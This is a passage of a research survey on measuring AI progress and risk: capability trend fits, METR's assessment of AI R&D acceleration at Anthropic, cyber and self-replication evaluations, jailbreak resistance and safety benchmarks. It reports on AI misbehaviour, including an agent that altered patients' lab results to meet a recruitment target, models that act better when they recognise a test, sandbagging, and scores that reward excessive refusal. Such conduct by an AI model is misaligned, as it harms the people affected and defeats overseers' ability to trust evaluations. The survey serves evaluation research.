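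Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it judges curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each, Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
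|---|---|
| Single straight line | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Line with an optional bend | At most one change of rate, if the data justify it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A rate that rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that grows by a constant percentage |
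| Hyperbolic | A rate that becomes infinite on a definite date |

Epoch AI tested how well each curve forecast later models. It fitted the curve to the earliest models only, measured its error on those released in the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit stopped at June 2024. Epoch AI then dropped individual models to see whether a different curve would perform best, and kept every curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials.

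It also prepared four versions of the data: record-setters only, the main numbered releases of three large developers, and two daily series of the best available score. One daily series holds the score flat between records, and the other draws a straight line between them. The daily series keep periods with many releases from counting more than periods with few. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

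Three measures sped up relative to a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted these measures best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. However, several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

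WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break.

The three positive results are not fully independent. METR's horizons feed into the ECI, and the ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath. All three also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The reasoning split has some benefit of hindsight, since few people in early 2024 would have known to fit a second trend line. The study is good evidence that progress on checkable tasks became faster in 2024, but it provides little evidence about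 writing, management or scientific judgment.

### How soon a change of pace would show

Ho and colleagues report that their capability scale can detect rapid accelerations, such as the one some forecasters expect when AI automates AI research. How quickly any such method works depends mainly on the size of the change and the scatter of models around the trend. If the old rate and the date of the break are known, the standard error of the change in rate is

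$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter and $t_i$ is the time between the break and the release of model $i$. The sum grows slowly at first, because models released just after a break have had no time to move away from the old line. The table assumes an old rate of 13 ECI points a year, a new record every two months, and 80% power, which requires a change of about 2.8 standard errors.

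| Change | Scatter of 2 points | Scatter of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles | 6 months | 8 months |
| Pace rises by 30% | 12 months | 20 months |

These delays are underestimates, because nobody knows the exact old rate or the date of the break. A government that relied on public scores might learn of a 30% acceleration a year or two after it began. A developer can detect the acceleration sooner because it has scores for its unreleased models.

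### The case against exponential growth

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the last, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had tried a similar curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

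They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, base ability and reasoning multiply each other:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

$h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is the contribution of the base model, and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. $b$ and $r$ each follow their own S-shaped curve, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the sizes of these contributions. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time. As one technology levels off, the next drives growth, which stops only after the last one has passed its inflection point.

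The S-curve fits the 15 models more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But both errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the data. METR's interval for GPT-5 on its newer tasks is six hours wide. Measuring errors in minutes also makes the early models almost irrelevant, because no curve can miss GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds by much. METR fitted its curve to logarithms, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct, and they present their work as a demonstration that forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast.

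Later data count heavily against the simple S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A curve with its inflection point between them in June must therefore level off somewhere between 188 and 276 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. That single estimate is noisy and would be weak evidence alone, but Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours on the new tasks, with a lower bound of 8.5 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks than on the original ones, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives at most about seven hours, which is still below that lower bound.

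The two-part model is harder to refute. It implies slower growth in the time horizon after June 2026, when METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. The ECI shows no slowdown so far, since GPT-6 Astra's score that September was at the top of the range that the earlier trend predicted. If capabilities keep rising, one can add a third S-curve for whatever came after reasoning. The model can fit data with or without a plateau, but using it to forecast either outcome requires knowing how many breakthroughs remain.

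Ge and colleagues are right about the underlying statistical problem. When an S-curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, an exponential with the same early growth is only 11% higher. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high, and that gap is about the size of METR's error for a single recent model. A good fit to past growth therefore gives almost no warning of a ceiling until much of the progress toward it has already happened.

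### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is now speeding up AI research and development (AI R&D). The investigation ran for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and METR was able to include unreleased models.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code statistics and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

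The main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's ECI values. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line in two pieces and compares their slopes.

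Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The series includes three recent unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. An unreleased model from 2022 extends the series further back.

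METR's overall judgment is more cautious than the statistical interval. It thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has probably doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the pace were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team did not fully agree. Before seeing the evidence, they had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute.

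The newest models strongly affect the result here, as they do in the invented series. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR got 1.9 by adding models Anthropic has not released. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The internal models make that reading harder to defend. Analysts who mix public and internal models also need to date them consistently. If they dated public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, the newest would appear too early. If that shortened a year of progress to nine months, the pace would look a third faster.

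The public frontier across all developers has sped up much less. It rose about 16 ECI points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 13 to 14 in the earlier estimates. Marcus made a similar point in May 2026, citing a chart by Naam that showed Mythos not far from the ECI trend. The two results can both be true, because Anthropic may have accelerated while other companies did not, its unreleased models may be well ahead of its public ones, and the AECI uses different tests. But the 1.9 figure is not a measurement of the whole industry.

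The baseline could also inflate the ratio. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below the company's normal rate, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The AECI's focus on checkable tasks could exaggerate the acceleration as well. Other evidence suggests the acceleration could be understated, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

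### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, so its current progress would be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be otherwise.

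The evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people replied with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual staff do. Interviewees said that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own.

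Code output is more objective but still needs interpretation. In a personal research note, METR's Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. The assumption that a line is worth as much is strong, because people using a model may produce longer code, or code they would once have considered not worth the effort.

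METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

### The redactions and Anthropic's own account

Readers cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development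 amid slowdown calls*.

Outsiders could still test part of the result by fitting a trend to the public ECI scores of Anthropic's released models alone, with the same break in October 2025. A ratio well above 1 would support METR's estimate, while one near 1 would mean that the finding depends on the unreleased models or the internal tests.

Anthropic's figures have risen through the year. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI made research at the company significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). As thezvi reads it, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, before the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. The August statement compares research with and without AI, whereas the slope ratio compares two periods. A company could double its pace between two periods while AI contributed less than a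 doubling, as in METR's central estimates.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, found less conviction behind this rating than before, because models had saturated the company's best task-based tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

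METR had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February, writing in its May review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said the argument did not account for the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. The later assessment uses internal benchmark scores and compute records, which are much better evidence than that survey.

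Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to specify. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would have harmed Anthropic commercially and shown competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

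That is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding a table of dates and index scores with the model names removed. Others could use the table to refit the trend, and competitors would learn little from it about the trend's causes. McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models. Later in November, Naam wrote that Anthropic had still not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

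## Tracking risks across model generations

A more capable model is not necessarily a more dangerous one. The risk from a model, meaning the harm one should expect from its use, depends on five things:

- Ability is what the model can do, such as finding a weakness in a computer network.
- Propensity is what the model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to deceive its user but almost never do so.
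- Safeguards are measures that prevent harmful use, such as filters that check the model's answers.
- Access is who can use the model and in what form. If the developer publishes the model itself, users can remove its safeguards.
- Exposure is how many people a harmful act would reach and how well protected they are.

In this invented example of misuse, a new model triples the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the entries in each column gives the number of people harmed.

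| | Older model | Newer, nothing else changed | Newer, better protected | Newer, free to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (access) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the model agrees to (propensity) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Share the filters miss (safeguards) | 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of success (ability) | 2% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| People harmed per success (exposure) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
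| People harmed | 80 | 240 | 30 | 600 |

The same gain in ability can triple the harm, cut it by more than half or multiply it by 7.5, depending on the other four factors. Real estimates are harder because the factors affect each other. For example, an attacker who meets a good filter may switch to a model without one. The calculation should also exclude successes people would have had without the model. Published series usually track one of the five factors at a time, most often ability.

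### Cyber attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' cyber ability by time horizon, using METR's method. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the 50% time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model kept this figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The later estimate covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so the revision does not mean that the pace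 suddenly changed between November and February.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks. If the six long tasks are typical, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is at least eight hours, almost five doublings above Sonnet 4.5's. At 4.7 months each, those doublings would have taken 23 months, but they took under eight. AISI says it is too early to tell whether this was an isolated jump or a faster trend.

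AISI keeps the token limit so that results stay comparable over time. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons. But newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the series probably understates recent growth. It also understates what a determined attacker could do, since a better harness raised one model's score on a separate set of AISI's tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

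AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in a long sequence of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but this difference could be due to chance. The newer version was the first model to complete AISI's second range, which it did in three of ten attempts.

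Like scores that give no credit for partly correct answers, completion rates on such a long sequence can jump suddenly. If the steps are independent:

| Success rate per step | 90% | 95% | 98.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing all 32 steps | 3% | 19% | 60% |

The average number of steps completed, which AISI also plots, is therefore a better measure to track across model generations than the share of completed attacks. Neither measure shows how a model would do against a well-protected organisation, because the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

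### Self-replication

AISI also tracks abilities that a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. It uses 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench. These cover obtaining a model's weights (its parameters) and computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and keeping it running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

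A model that averages 60% across the four stages may have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. For example, if it succeeded at the stages 95%, 85%, 40% and 20% of the time, its chance of completing all four in a row would be about 6%. In the real results, the best models also did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tests, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Most importantly, the series measures only what models can do. When AISI published the report, it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

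### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

On AISI's open-ended biology questions, experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. Models scored about 23% in 2022 (about 40% below the expert score) and up to about 61% in 2025 (60% above it).

Language models also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In an AISI study, non-experts with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet.

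A novice would still have to carry out such a procedure by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, of whether LLMs help novices do this. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 153, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

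Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

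The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The participants also received equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

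AISI says that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task, though their result does not settle the question. AISI's finding could arise simply because more motivated people both use the model more and work harder.

The main problem with using this trial to track change over time is that it provides only one data point, so it cannot show whether the benefit is growing. The models it tested are also now more than a year old. Repeating it would be expensive, because a new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Measuring the change between two trials would require even more people, because both results contain error. Intermediate steps are a more practical outcome to track,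 since even people who never finish provide information.

### How well safeguards resist attack

For every system it has tested, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Recording only whether an attack succeeded would show no change across systems, so AISI also records how long its experts needed. For biological misuse, they needed ten minutes to defeat one of two systems released six months apart and over seven hours to defeat the other.

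That is about a fortyfold improvement, but it compares only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. Simple attacks worked on other recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to attack on other subjects. The time experts need also depends on how skilled they are. If they learn from earlier attacks, a system with equally strong safeguards will seem weaker the next year.

Safeguards do not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. In a public attack competition, models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into defences.

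The availability of open models limits what those defences can achieve. AISI cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. A dangerous ability that strong safeguards block today may therefore be available without them within a year. The delay still gives defenders time to prepare.

### Comparing propensities

More ability always improves a model's chance of success, or at least does not reduce it, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent this by multiplying two of the logistic curves used in IRT:

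$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The slope $a$ controls how sharply the probability of success falls outside that range, and $A$ sets the highest probability to 1.

Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the chance of $500. If the suitable range of risk aversion is −3 to 1 and the slope is 1.65, the formula gives a 100% chance of the right choice for a model with a risk aversion of −1, 54% at −3 or 1, and 17% at 2.

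Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models with instructions that pushed them towards or away from four tendencies, such as taking risks or answering questions beyond their knowledge. The measured tendency usually followed the instructions closely. This is good evidence that the method detects real shifts, but it also means that a propensity score describes a model only under particular instructions. Developers often change their models' instructions between releases, so tracking a propensity across generations requires testing every model under the same ones.

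Information about propensities also improved predictions of which questions models would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks, but only by 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four tendencies did not include deception, and a test designed for one trait may provide little information about another. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of traits so that future results are easier to compare.

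A more direct approach is to put successive models in the same tempting situation and count how often they misbehave. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 simulated work assignments, each in two versions. In one assignment, a model has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database so they would qualify.

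Twelve recent models broke such rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs. The rate rose from one generation to the next in four model families and fell in five, so there was no consistent improvement. With 80 runs per model, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of at least 9 points, so small changes between generations could be due to chance. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which broke no rules in its runs, could have a true failure rate of up to 8.8% in such scenarios.

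These results also show that a frontier line summarizes propensity poorly. It would fall to 0% with Claude Opus 4.7 and stay there, even though Grok 4.20 misbehaved in most of its runs. Plotting every major model, or an average weighted by usage, is more useful for propensities.

A model's size does not reliably predict its risks. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two generations of Google's Gemini models. In Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In Gemini 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash, with scores of 1.46 and 1.53.

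Cheating on tests is especially hard to compare across model generations because it depends on opportunity. A stronger model may cheat less because it can solve more tasks honestly, or cheat more because it finds more loopholes. Testers can partly separate these effects by reporting cheating separately for tasks the model can and cannot solve honestly. They also need to use the same judge for every model. Costa cites evidence that different language models can give identical answers different scores.

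### When models recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

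Recognition can create a downward trend by itself. Suppose two generations of a model both misbehave in 20% of situations they believe are real and 2% of situations they recognise as tests:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 10% | 70% |
| Measured misbehaviour | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Misbehaviour in situations it believes are real | 20% | 20% |

The measured rate of misbehaviour falls by 59%, but behaviour in real use does not change. Testers could report misbehaviour separately for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it does not. This would help, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

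Test awareness can also distort ability scores. A model that knows it is being tested could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which could hide a dangerous ability. AISI found that models can sandbag when instructed to, but as of its trends report it had not detected any doing so on their own.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), by Rivera, Shah and colleagues, tests a way to detect models that change their behaviour during a test. The researchers told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. A model that changes its behaviour on only some questions tends to produce an odd pattern of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. A check for such patterns detected 80% to 100% of these cases, but it also flagged one in ten normal models.

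The same check caught only 35% of models that became more cautious on every question, because their answers still formed a plausible pattern. A second check, which compared each model with its own earlier results, caught 84%. This second check does not help with a new generation, which has no earlier results. A real change in the new model could look the same as a general change in how it behaves during tests. The method also has not yet been tested on a model trained to evade it.

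### Safety scores and general capability

Some safety scores rise mainly because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model and compared it with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with both capability and training compute. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

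Two measures of how well models satisfy human preferences, which developers often treat as a sign of alignment, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so by this standard the preference tests were hardly distinct from capability tests. The preference tests still have some use, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may well be safer in some ways. But a rising score is weak evidence that a developer has done anything specific to improve safety.

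Later work suggests that how closely safety scores correlate with capability depends on what a test measures and how it is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models must identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

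R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The relationship was reversed in fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, where more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). These samples are small, and an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks that was strong among seven models disappeared among 18.

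Averaging safety benchmarks can also reward models for refusing too much. Rivera and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If an average includes several refusal tests and only one test of harmless requests, a model can improve its score by refusing more of everything.

The problem can also occur within one benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets from HELM Safety, a widely used suite, and found that three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, still separated models but seemed to measure several tendencies. A statistical model with separate scores for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results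 better than any single score did. About a quarter of HarmBench's questions concern copyright, so a new AI model that went from failing all of these to passing them would gain about 25 points even if it were just as willing to help with a weapon.

A series of safety scores is therefore most informative when it keeps such behaviours separate and shows general capability beside them.

### From a curve to a threshold

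Developers use risk measurements to make decisions, so they have to turn a continuous series of results into a yes or no. OpenAI does this by setting levels of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

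In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as a precaution as High capability in cybersecurity, making it the company's first launch at that level in that category. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it confirmed that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

The seven months between the classifications at the two launches do not measure the pace of progress, because the distance between levels is unknown and a model may be just above a threshold or far beyond it. Precaution also affects the dates. Suppose a threshold is at 100 and a model's estimated ability is 90. The developer can rule out a crossing if the margin of error is 5, but not if it is 15. When models saturate the available tests, uncertainty grows, and a cautious developer will declare a crossing earlier.

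When a model crosses a threshold, the risk to the public does not necessarily rise as much as the model's ability. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so access and safeguards changed along with ability. A record that contains only "High" and "Critical" does not show those changes in access and safeguards.

A yes-or-no judgement can also be correct for inadequate reasons. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

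### Counting incidents

Incident counts are based on real events, so they seem to avoid the problems of artificial tests. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

That growth rate depends on when the incidents are counted. The same comparison implies 149 incidents for 2023, but the previous edition of the AI Index reported 123. Late reports probably explain most of the difference. Comparing the two editions' headline figures would give growth of 89% instead of 56%.

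The number of reported incidents is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the rate of incidents per use and the share of incidents that are reported. If use doubles and the share reported rises from 10% to 15%, the count triples even if the rate of incidents per use stays the same. The count can also understate growth in risk if journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of failure, victims don't know that AI was involved, or companies keep internal incidents private.

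Total counts are therefore poor evidence about whether newer models are safer. Counts of severe incidents are somewhat better because such incidents are harder to miss, and better still if researchers use a fixed definition and wait for late reports. Dividing these counts by usage would help further, but developers rarely publish detailed enough usage figures. A single well-documented incident is still enough to show that a failure can happen outside a test.

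## Checking trends against forecasts and real work

Analysts can check whether a capability trend correctly predicted how later models performed, and whether it matches what AI systems do in ordinary work. A trend can pass the first check and fail the second, because a benchmark score may be easy to predict but a poor measure of how useful a model is.

### How a backtest works

In a backtest, an analyst gives a forecasting method only the data available up to a past date, then scores its predictions against what came later:

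1. Choose a past date and set aside everything newer, including later corrections to old scores.
2. Fit every part of the method to the remaining data.
3. Predict the scores of models released in the next period, ideally with an interval around each prediction.
4. Measure the error. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

5. Move the date forward, add the newer models to the data and repeat.
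6. Compare the error with that of a very simple rule, such as predicting that the best score will not change.

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score and $y_i$ the actual one. Squaring makes large misses count more. Misses of 2, 4 and 12 points average 6, but their RMSE is 7.4.

### Six routes to a forecast

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two routes predict a score directly from release date or training compute, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either the model's Arena rating, which comes from users' votes, or the first principal component of its results on other benchmarks. With $x$ for date or log-compute and $z$ for ability, the two stages are

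$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, which is the same kind of curve as the direct route, so the extra stage doesn't make the forecast more flexible. It helps because it uses more data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models but the S-curve to all models, so they also used weaker models to estimate how ability relates to scores.

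They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
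| Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

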